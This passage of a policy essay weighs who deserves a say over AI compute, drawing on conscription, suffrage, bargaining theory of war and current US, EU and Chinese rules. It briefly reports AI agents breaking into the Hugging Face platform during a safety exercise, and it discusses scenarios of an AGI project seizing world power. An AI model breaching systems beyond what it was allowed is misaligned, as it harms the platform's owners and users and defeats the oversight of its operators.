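Modern states offer many more cases to study. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested two explanations of how conscription, or compulsory military service, might extend the vote to more people. The first is that governments grant the vote in exchange for citizens' acceptance of being made to fight. The second is that governments fear revolt, because conscription gathers large numbers of armed men who might rise up, especially when a war has just ended and they no longer have a foreign enemy to fight.

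The researchers combined existing datasets on conscription, war and voting rights from around the world. They excluded the years in which a country already let all men vote, which left 1,371 observations, each covering one country in one year. In 47 of these, the government extended the vote to men from more social classes, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985. The researchers then used logit models, which estimate how the probability of an event changes with other factors, and controlled for income, economic growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil and minerals.

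Conscription made no detectable difference to suffrage extensions in peacetime. Countries without it had a predicted chance of about 1.5 per cent of extending the vote in any given year, whether or not they were at war. For countries with it, the chance was 2.3 per cent in peace and 11.9 per cent in war. Conscription had no such association with extensions to women alone, as one would expect if governments were rewarding the people they drafted. It also had no clear association with transitions to democracy, even just after wars, when armed men should have been most threatening. Ingesson and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a trade of votes for military service better than it fits governments' fear of armed men.

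The result depends on only 47 events, and fewer took place in countries that were at war with a conscript army. The researchers say they cannot rule out a hidden common cause. Their test also doesn't fully separate gratitude from need, since a wartime government may offer conscripts the vote because it fears they will refuse to report for duty or keep fighting. Canada in 1917 fits either explanation. The government needed conscripts, conscription was unpopular, and Parliament gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and those under 21.

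Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* finds strong support for the view that the threat of revolution drove suffrage reform in Europe from 1820 to 1938, and some evidence that war did too. Aidt and Jensen could not observe rulers' fear of revolution directly, so they compared the timing and extent of reform with revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Their results are compatible with the findings on conscription, because Ingesson and colleagues looked specifically for a threat from conscript soldiers, and civilian crowds can also frighten a government.

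### The argument that women could not enforce the law

The dispute over votes for women was a hard test of the principle that those who fight should be heard, because opponents of women's suffrage used it to justify excluding women. One of them, the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, had once supported women's suffrage, but in *Letters to a Friend on Votes for Women* (1909) he argued that government ultimately rests on physical force, which men possess and women do not.

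The argument assumes that a law works only if somebody can make people obey it. The losing side in a vote normally obeys, partly because the size of the majority shows that resistance would fail. On this view, women should not vote because their votes could create majorities that are unable to enforce the law. Suppose that fifty men and fifty women vote on a measure, and that forty of the women support it but only fifteen of the men. It passes by 55 votes to 45, although the men oppose it by 35 to 15. If those 35 men refuse to obey, the supporters may be unable to compel them, and people then learn that they can ignore an election.

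Anyone who believes that soldiers deserve a say *because* no decision can stand without them has to explain what is wrong with Dicey's argument against votes for women. Suffragists most often answered that no country gave out votes according to strength. Old men, disabled men and clergymen all voted. Britain relied on volunteers until the First World War, so most male voters had never served, while property rules denied the vote to many of the young labourers who filled the ranks. Dicey's side could reply that the law has to deal in broad classes, and that men as a class were stronger. But then a decision would be in danger only if the sexes voted as opposing blocs, and husbands, wives, brothers and sisters usually divide along other lines. Rich and poor men were much more likely to vote as blocs, yet Britain had kept extending the franchise to poorer men.

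Suffragists also disputed the account of how law works. To enforce a tax, a government sends a few officials and police officers rather than setting its supporters to fight its opponents. The officials and police act because they regard the law as valid, and most people pay without seeing them. Whoever has recognised authority can therefore call on force, and women's votes could confer authority as well as men's. New Zealand had let women vote since 1893, and its courts and police carried on as before. A defender of the physical-force argument could reply that New Zealand had never faced the extreme case, in which women carried a measure that most men were determined to resist. Such a law might well fail, but so might a law passed by a majority of men that the army was determined to resist, and few people would conclude from this that only soldiers should vote.

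John Stuart Mill had rejected the idea that people should be denied a say because they are weak decades earlier. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that people need the vote to protect themselves from misgovernment, and that women need it more than men because, being physically weaker, they depend more on the law. If he was right, people who lack the power to enforce decisions have a stronger claim to a say for that reason.

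Other suffragists accepted that contribution mattered and pointed out that women paid taxes, worked, and risked their lives in childbirth. The First World War strengthened this argument, and Ingesson and colleagues consider women's part in the war effort the main reason Britain enfranchised some of them in 1918. But the law did not follow contribution closely. It gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property requirement and left out women in their twenties, many of whom had worked in munitions factories.

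Some women set out to show that they could also refuse to cooperate. The Women's Tax Resistance League, founded in 1909, urged its members to withhold taxes until they had the vote, and militant suffragettes broke windows and went on hunger strike in prison. The campaigners weakened Dicey's factual premise by showing that a government needed women's cooperation too, but they accepted his principle that people who can obstruct a government have a claim to be heard by it.

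It is still at least prudent to include people who can wreck a decision, but that does not justify leaving everyone else out. To justify that, Dicey also had to assume that adding weaker voters makes laws unenforceable, and the experience of countries where women vote has not supported this assumption.

### Contribution and the power to refuse

Two grounds for a soldier's say remain, and they have different strengths. The first is contribution. Someone who has given much to a shared undertaking, especially under compulsion and at the risk of death, has a claim to help decide how it is run. The person keeps that claim even when they can no longer serve. Aristotle mentions the Malians, a people of central Greece, whose governing body consisted of men who had completed their military service.

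People can contribute in many ways besides fighting, a point that helped the suffragists, but whether a contribution earns someone a say may also depend on what they have already received for it. Under the definition Ingesson and colleagues use, conscripts get little or no pay. A mercenary is paid and can hardly demand a vote as well. A cloud company that rents chips to a developer at the market price is more like the mercenary in this respect, while a writer whose books the developer used without payment to train its model is closer to the conscript.

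The second ground is the power to refuse, which depends on what people can do now rather than what they have done in the past. This power gives others a reason to bargain with them, but by Aristotle's reasoning about tyrants it does not make their demands just. They can also lose it. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that technology largely explained their size. Railways allowed states to move and supply mass armies in the nineteenth century, and in the late twentieth, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made such armies less desirable. A state that needs fewer soldiers has less to fear from their refusal, and automated armies would reduce that need further.

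The two grounds, past contribution and the power to refuse, often favour the same people, as they did in the New Model Army, but they can conflict. A disabled veteran has contributed a great deal but can no longer withhold anything the army needs. A company that has just bought a cluster can switch the machines off, even though it has contributed nothing yet.

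## The argument that a decision holds only if those who could break it accept it

Anyone who wants a decision about a computing cluster to last has a practical reason to get the agreement of the company that can switch it off, even if that company has no moral claim to a say in how others use it. Aristotle made the same point when he warned that men able to use force will not accept permanent subjection. Modern writers on democracy and war have developed his warning into a theory that people who lose a decision comply with it when complying serves them better than resisting.

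### Voting as a count that replaces a fight

The English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen made this argument bluntly in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), an attack on John Stuart Mill. He held that parliamentary government is a mild kind of compulsion, in which people count heads instead of breaking them. *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), the foreword to a modern edition, traces this view to Thomas Hobbes, who also thought that people's interests permanently conflict and that social order depends on force. Stephen expected universal suffrage to change little, because it would cut political power into little bits and whoever swept the most into one heap would govern. In a democracy that would be the "wirepullers", who are good at organising votes.

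The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology* that if voters are roughly equal in strength, a majority could coerce the minority. Both sides learn this in advance from the vote count, so the minority does not resist. In *The Sociology of Georg Simmel* he compares voting to diplomacy between hostile powers, where each side normally yields only if the other can show it that it would lose at least as much by fighting as by giving in.

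Simmel describes another reason for the minority to yield. If the voters form a single group with a will of its own, the majority can claim to speak for the whole group, and the minority *ought* to accept the result, not merely submit to it. Without such unity, people have often insisted on unanimity. In Leiden in 1266, a simple majority of the city's eight jurors could decide a court case, because the law was already settled, but all eight had to agree to admit an outsider as a citizen, because that affected the whole town's conflicting interests. But unanimity lets one objector impose inaction on everyone else. Until 1592 any member of the Cortes of Aragon, the kingdom's parliament, could block its decisions, which suited the Spanish kings who wanted to suppress the Cortes.

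The governments and companies that control compute are hardly a single group in Simmel's sense. If most of them voted to limit training runs, an outvoted company or state would have little reason to regard the majority's will as its own. It would comply only if it expected to do worse by refusing. The veto of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council rests on similar reasoning about powerful states.

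The political scientist Adam Przeworski asked why people with guns obey people without them after an election. Przeworski (1999), in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, defends defining democracy as only a system in which competitive elections choose the rulers. He first considers an even simpler system, where a coin toss decides who governs. The winner gets more than half of what there is to share, but a constitution prevents it from taking everything, and it must toss the coin again when its term ends. The loser would gain in the short run by rebelling, but it does better to wait if it has a good enough chance of winning a later toss and enough to gain from winning. The winner also has a reason to keep tossing, since refusing could start a rebellion, so both sides can follow the rules without believing in them.

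Unlike a coin toss, an election shows how many people support each side and what they would resist. Przeworski calls voting "flexing muscles". He quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 that people adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, giving authority to the side that already had force. But Przeworski adds that votes stop predicting who would win a fight once war becomes professional and technical, because a small army with good weapons can defeat a large number of voters.

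His evidence on how long democracies last gives the theory some support. Democracies were more likely to collapse when one party held over two-thirds of the legislature's seats, as one would expect if losers comply because they hope to win later. But a country's income mattered far more than any other factor he examined, and no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* (2023) describes how the hope of winning can disappear. If one party's leaders expect the other to rig the next election, they have less reason to follow the rules, and their rule-breaking then alarms the other party.

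James Fearon, another political scientist, accepts that elections work only if the losers would rather comply than fight, but he thinks Przeworski doesn't explain why elections are needed. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) he works out when both sides would accept elections. Suppose that a fight would destroy 30 per cent of what government is worth, and that the rich would have an 80 per cent chance of winning it. The rich will accept elections only if they expect to win at least 56 per cent of them, and the poor will accept them only if the rich win no more than 86 per cent. A weighted coin would meet those conditions more cheaply, so Fearon argues that the value of elections lies in coordination. Many citizens may privately suspect that a ruler is cheating them, but none wants to protest alone. If everyone knows when the next election is due, a ruler who cancels it gives them all a signal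 to protest at the same time.

### The least each party will accept

In this theory, a party will accept a settlement only if its share is worth at least as much as its outside option, which is what it can expect if it refuses to agree and fights. Party i's outside option is worth p(i)V − c(i), where V is the value of whatever the parties are dividing, p(i) is party i's chance of winning a conflict over it, and c(i) is what party i would lose by fighting even if it won.

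Take two parties, A and B, dividing something worth 100, with costs of 15 each.

| Chances of winning (A, B) | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Shares for A that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 45 | 25 | 45 to 75 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 65 | 5 | 65 to 95 |

An equal split holds in the first case, since 50 is more than either side's minimum. It fails in the second because A has become stronger and expects to get 65 by fighting. The split is just as fair as in the first case, and B has done nothing wrong.

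A different split, such as 70 for A and 30 for B, would still keep the peace. More generally, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that because fighting is costly, there is always a range of settlements that both sides prefer to it, provided that they do not enjoy taking risks and can divide what they are fighting over. If both sides are risk-neutral, the range is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, which is 30 in both rows of the table.

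If the decision also harms a third party, C, by 40, but C can neither win a conflict nor make one more damaging for the others, then there is no minimum that C must receive. A and B can divide the 100 between them, leave C with the loss, and still have a stable agreement. Similarly, rivals for political power can settle how to compete long before they let everyone else take part. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) observes that when countries leave autocracy, competitive elections tend to come before broad political inclusion.

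### Why parties fight when a better deal exists

If a deal that suits everyone always exists, we need to explain why wars happen. Fearon's first explanation is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not. If A and B both felt certain of winning, each would demand at least 85 of the 100, and no split could satisfy them. Talking may not correct their mistakes, because each gains from exaggerating its strength and so neither can simply believe the other. Revealing a real advantage, such as a plan of attack, may also destroy that advantage.

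In his other main explanation, the parties know each other's strength perfectly but cannot trust each other to keep a deal. One cause is an advantage from striking first. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.8 if it attacks first but only 0.4 if B does. A then needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 45, but there is only 100 to divide. Both would prefer a peaceful split to a war, but whatever the split, one of them will be tempted to break it. Fearon doubts that many wars start from this temptation alone and thinks it more often makes other quarrels harder to settle.

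A coming shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose that A and B divide 100 every year for ten years, and that in a war each side would lose 15 once and the winner would take everything from then on. B's chance of winning is 0.4 this year and will be 0.2 from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 15 = 385 to B. If B waits, A will need to offer it only what a war next year would be worth to B, which is 0.2 × 900 − 15 = 165 over the remaining nine years. Even if A gave B the whole 100 this year, B would end up with only 265. A would promise more to avoid a war, but nobody can hold A to that promise once it is stronger. B therefore fights now, even if it does not expect A to attack, because it would have to accept a worse settlement later.

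A concession can itself cause such a shift if it hands over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Similarly, a party that gives up chips or training time now may have weaker models to bargain with later.

Fearon allowed that some disputes might be over things that cannot be divided, though he doubted that this explained many wars, and Powell (2006) argues that even those cases are failures of commitment. *War Is in the Error Term* accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what makes an agreement fragile than for predicting when it will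 break.

### What would make a cap on training runs hold

Suppose governments and developers agreed that nobody would run a training job above a fixed number of operations. Without this agreement, they would race, which need not involve violence. V is then the value of leading in AI, p(i) is a party's chance of leading if everyone races, and c(i) is what that party would lose by racing, including money and the damage from accidents.

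A party's share of the world's compute is a poor guide to whether it could break the cap. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, but that would be enough for dozens of clusters of 20,000 H100s, each able to reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A cap at 10²⁸ operations would be much harder to break, since a month-long run would need 2 million H100s, more than any frontier developer was using at the end of 2025. But a developer could use fewer chips for longer, and a cap that high would permit almost everything developers now do.

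Whether a forbidden run is detected depends on where it takes place. A cloud company might notice one by a customer, but a developer with its own data centre has no supplier watching it, and a government that hosts a secret project can keep inspectors out. If a hidden run could produce a lasting lead, each party would have a reason to start one before its rivals did, and even parties that preferred the cap might not trust it to hold.

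Regular reporting could help for the reason Fearon gives for fixed elections. If every developer had to publish an audited account of its compute on the same date, a missing report would alert everyone at once. Independent inspectors might also protect parties that obey. Marinov and Hyde (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that reputable election observers help citizens unite against a government that commits fraud and discredit losers who falsely allege it. Similarly, an inspector could clear a developer whose rivals accuse it of cheating to justify breaking the cap themselves. The comparison is loose, because the parties to a cap would be a few governments and companies rather than millions of voters, and they would have more to hide.

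A worldwide cap would fail if the United States rejected it, since most AI compute is on US territory. It might also fail if China rejected it, because American companies and officials would be unlikely to accept a limit that their main rival had refused. A cap on the use of existing chips would still hold if ASML or TSMC rejected it. Most countries could reject a cap without any effect, unless they offered to host a developer trying to escape it.

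Companies are in a weaker position than these governments because a state can enforce rules on them. Fearon's model of war assumes that nobody can enforce agreements, which is roughly true between the United States and China but not between two companies in California. If Congress passed a cap and the government could impose ruinous fines, a developer that disliked the cap would lose so much by refusing that it would accept poor terms. The government would still need enough cooperation to learn what the developer was doing, but it would not need the developer's consent to every rule. The bargaining argument therefore supports consulting the company more clearly than giving it a veto.

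Whether a split holds depends on the parties' beliefs about danger as well as on their chips. If A and B both came to expect a loss of 40 each from a race, instead of 15, then even with chances of 0.8 and 0.2, A's minimum would fall to 40 and B's would drop below zero, so the equal split would hold again. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated will expect a smaller loss and demand more. Harm to other people affects the calculation only if the parties care about it or expect to pay for it.

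No agreement could list every case in advance. Somebody would have to decide, for example, whether a new technique counts as training. Przeworski argues that rivals do not simply sign a permanent contract reflecting their strength because whoever decided the unlisted questions could use that power to weaken the others. His solution is to settle by contract whatever the parties can specify and let control over the rest pass from one to another. Under a cap, the power to interpret the rules could rotate in the same way.

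### Whether force gives anyone a right

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762, Book I, chapter 3) that force does not create right. Yielding to force, he wrote, is an act of necessity, or at most of prudence. Someone stopped by a robber with a pistol may have to hand over their purse, but they have no duty to do so if they can keep it from him. If force did create right, the right would vanish as soon as someone stronger came along.

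A defender of the bargaining argument can agree with all of this. The argument concerns whom to include if an agreement is to last, and Simmel had already separated what a minority must do from what it ought to do. But the defender then has no grounds to object when a party becomes strong enough to break the agreement and does so. Rousseau also thought that even the strongest cannot stay in charge unless others come to see obedience as a duty. If he was right, a settlement based only on strength lacks a sense of duty that would help it last. Przeworski disagrees, saying he knows of no evidence that taking part in a decision makes people more likely to comply with it.

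John Rawls made the moral objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that giving to each person "according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling matters by force. His example came from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who imagined two musicians in adjoining rooms, Matthew with a trumpet and Luke with a piano. Each would like to play alone. Failing that, Matthew would rather have both play at once than neither, while Luke prefers silence to the noise, so Matthew can threaten to play regardless. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Rawls did not think it just to reward Matthew for minding the noise less. In a race for AI, a developer that worries less about accidents would have the same kind of advantage over a cautious one.

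Threats can affect votes as well as bargains. Using a statistical model of strategic voting, Bas and Stone estimate in *Probabilistic Democracy* that voters often re-elect leaders because they fear the conflict that might follow a defeat. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but if it is correct, some election results reflect fear of a leader as well as the leader's popularity.

One reply is that the weak may suffer most if a fair settlement collapses. With chances of 0.8 and 0.2, B can expect only 5 from a fight. If A will not accept an equal split, B is much better off with the unequal 70–30 split. Another reply is that the condition sets only minimums. Once A has 65 and B has 5, the parties could use the remaining 30 to make their division fairer or to compensate C for most of its loss of 40, and the agreement would still hold. Both replies give good reasons to accept a bargain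 that reflects power, but neither gives A and B a reason to spend the surplus on C.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls raised a further objection, about stability. He called an arrangement a *modus vivendi* if each side accepts it only because of the current balance of power. His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each side thought rulers should uphold the true religion, so each would have ended toleration if it had become strong enough. Rawls contrasted this with an agreement that people support on moral grounds, which they would keep even if their own side grew stronger. The move from 0.6 to 0.8 in the table shows the weakness of a *modus vivendi*. An agreement about compute could reach that point quickly, because the supply of AI chips is growing fast and the growth may favour some parties over others.

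The defender can answer that religious toleration began as a truce, but people who had lived with it long enough came to believe in it, and Rawls accepted that this could happen. A party that is growing stronger can also help preserve an agreement. Fearon notes that it may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because this removes its rivals' reason to attack early. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let the others make compensating gains. A state that pulled ahead in compute might similarly share access or accept tighter inspection, though it would have to do so before its lead became decisive.

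The last objection is that giving a say to those who can break a decision rewards people for becoming able to break it. Rousseau remarked that if the strongest were always right, all that would matter is to become the strongest. Suppose that B spends 10 to raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. Its minimum rises by 20, for a net gain of 10. If A then spends 10 to restore the old odds, each has spent 10 and gained nothing. A party may also fight to prove its strength. Fearon argues that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought wars they were likely to lose partly to show that they are hard to subdue. A government that built a large cluster to win a seat in talks on a compute cap would add to the capacity that the cap was meant to restrain.

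Negotiators could weaken this incentive by allocating seats according to compute held on a past date, so that new chips would bring no extra influence. But if power later shifted, some parties with no seat would be able to break the agreement. The prospect of a seat would probably add little to the largest companies' incentive to buy chips, since they already have strong commercial reasons to do so. It could matter much more to a government that has few chips and is deciding whether to pay for its own.

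## The case for governments, with and without compute of their own

A government with few chips can still have a say over compute because it can make laws. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic definition of a state as the body that claims a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. A company has no territory of its own, so wherever it builds a data centre, some government can order it to shut the data centre down.

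### What public authority adds to power

Governments have the power to break an agreement, which is reason enough to consult them. According to the argument from public authority, they are also entitled to decide, because the public has authorised them to. A cloud company can stop a training run by cutting off the customer, but it acts for its owners and only against its own customers. When an elected government stops a run, it applies a law to everyone in the same position, a court can review the decision, and voters can remove the people who made it. Rousseau's objection that force creates no right does not defeat this argument, because the right is supposed to come from the authorisation.

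Law can also coordinate companies that cannot easily coordinate themselves. Suppose that five developers all think a six-month pause would be safer. If one pauses alone, it falls six months behind its rivals and barely reduces the danger, so each waits for the others. If they agree to pause together, they may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to limit output together. A legislature can impose the same pause on all five at once, including any that would have refused.

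An unelected ruler can also impose rules on every company at once, so the moral part of the case for governments depends on how accountable a government is to the people it governs.

### Public control and nationalisation

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the extreme possibility that the governing board of the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become, in effect, a world government. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Whoever builds it first must decide whom it will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI then led quickly to systems far beyond human ability, that board might be able to automate nearly all of the economy, disarm other states and stop anyone from building a rival.

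If the first AGI project might end up governing, Forethought would rather a government led it than a company. Corporate boards were not designed to control political power and have not been tested at it. A chief executive could outwit the directors, collude with them, or ignore them once AGI existed. Even a board that kept control would answer to the largest shareholders, who are a small fraction of society. Forethought also expects that a government would eventually take over a private project, in haste and without involving other countries. It holds these views weakly, and claims only that the danger of an accidental world government is a reason for public control, not that public control is best overall.

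One of Forethought's own premises weighs against a public takeover of AI development. The premise is that a company is the least likely builder to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more force and can monitor it and take it over. Nobody has comparable control over a project run by a powerful government, so a public takeover would remove a check. Forethought proposes that several governments share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes more authoritarian.

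In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be left to control while other people's jobs, freedom and lives are at risk. He objects to a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it might kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and reads it as permission to kill up to 50. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for banning a release does not make smaller harms lawful. He has a stronger point about trust. Some of the companies' own researchers say that AI may kill everyone, and the public cannot see enough to know whether the companies are building something that dangerous or exaggerating to attract investors.

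That is a good argument for giving public officials access to the companies. Whether the state should also own them is harder to settle. As owner, it could stop a training run without proving that anyone had broken a rule, but it would also be regulating itself. And nationalising OpenAI or Anthropic would give the state very few chips, because both rent nearly all their compute.

### The powers now in force

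The European Union has the broadest powers over the models themselves. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the duties apply to models that companies offer in the EU, and the Commission cannot veto a training run outside it.

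The United States has no comparable federal statute, but some states have passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These laws give officials and the public more information but do not let a state forbid a company to start training.

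The US government has much stronger powers over hardware, but its export controls long let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted this trade with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

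Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, close to the 750 reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Even at their rated speed, that many chips would need about two years to do 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is far below the scale of frontier training.

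The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American permission if it starts using them to serve a Chinese company above the limit. Suppliers must get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for recipients with American headquarters. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

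### Talks between the United States and China

American officials cannot stop a training run in China, but the two governments have agreed to talk about the risks. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

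The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to prevent misunderstandings. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but none of these aims or commitments limits anyone's compute.

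The incident channel could still be useful. Fearon's first explanation for war was that each side misjudges the other, and a quick warning might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

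### Executives, foreigners and autocracies

The chip rule is a difficult case for the argument that governments can be trusted because they answer to legislatures. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It later supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its authority to such services. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS appears to claim this authority in the new rule without the bill. BIS now also maintains that its rules had forbidden the practice since 2023. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split within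 the government.

A defender of public authority can reply that Congress can still overturn the rule and companies can challenge it in court. No such check applies to a chief executive's decision about a training run. But these checks work slowly, and the rule took effect before the public could comment on it. Accountability is therefore a stronger argument for a statute, which elected representatives have debated and passed, than for an order from officials.

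Accountability to American voters also gives no say to a Malaysian whose employer must now obey an American rule about its customers, though the all-subjected principle would give that Malaysian one. The rule puts pressure on foreign governments too, because the Commerce Department has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions.

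Forethought accepts that a national project would leave most people out. It prefers a coalition of democracies that would offer everyone else large benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, but little formal power. It gives three reasons. The United States would probably refuse to give up enough power for a global democracy. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project. And moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one. This last calculation is about how many different moral views a government would contain, which is not a reason for the billions outside to accept decisions made without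 them.

Autocracies hold compute too. China has about a tenth of the world's total, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building large data centres. If a right to decide comes from accountability to voters, these governments have a much weaker claim than elected ones, though it may still be prudent to negotiate with China over a worldwide cap. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that authoritarian governments are also more likely to cause an AI catastrophe, because they suppress dissent and hide failures. It cites two Soviet examples, the Chernobyl disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea. The best-known AI accidents so far have involved American companies. In one, according to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety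 exercise. Such accidents may be easier to learn about in an open society, so the public record doesn't show which system is safer.

### Building or hosting data centres

A country with little compute can try to attract more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre, large but too small for frontier training, and applied it to ten countries. They estimated the centre's lifetime value from construction and operating costs, taxes, revenue and the time needed to start work. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion. Delay reduces that value more than any other problem they considered.

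| Change to the American project | Lost value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Doubled electricity price | 441 |
| Loss of state tax incentives | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

Chips make up most of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labour help little. Getting from approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first for value, the United States second and Germany last. One more year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, and a prolonged war in the Gulf would drop the UAE to sixth.

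Much of the relevant information is secret, and the researchers trust the trends more than any single figure. Demand also matters more than location, since a 5 per cent rise in revenue would add about 8.5 per cent to the centre's value, while the UAE's advantage over the United States is only 3.5 per cent. Still, governments can use the findings to bargain. A government that can speed up permits and grid connections can ask for clean power or tax payments in return, without spending much public money.

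Once a data centre is running, the host country can tax and inspect it, and can require the operator to keep certain data in the country and work with local partners. The host does not control the models that foreign companies train there, and it still needs foreign chips and software updates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues nevertheless compare hosts to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and think that even a single-digit percentage of world compute would give a country leverage if it could credibly take that share offline.

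Europe 2031, a scenario for the continent's future, similarly claims that foreign companies and governments will "think twice" before cutting off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute, but it gives no example of this happening. Europe has about 5 per cent now. The scenario expects a similar share in 2031 and imagines 15 per cent under a more ambitious policy. Its compute forecast, which builds on AI 2027's, is about 370 gigawatts worldwide by then, so the ambitious policy would require some 35 gigawatts beyond the 21 already expected in Europe. That addition alone is more than the 30 gigawatts the scenario counts in the whole world at the start of 2026.

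It is also unclear how much harm a host country could do by switching off 5 per cent of the world's compute. Europe 2031 estimates that world compute is growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, losing 5 per cent would set the total back by a little over three weeks. Customers who depended on those machines would suffer longer, but many of them would be the host's own citizens and businesses. Owning compute might protect a country more by letting it keep running models it already has than by giving it something to threaten to switch off.

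Malaysia shows how hosting can backfire. It hosts both American and Chinese cloud companies, which Tech Policy Press interprets as a way to have one superpower to turn to if the other threatens to cut it off. But its Chinese customers gave Washington a reason to restrict chip exports to Malaysia. Under the November rule, an American company can send chips to its own data centre there without a licence if it reports them, while a Malaysian company generally needs one.

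### Pooling compute, and Pax Silica

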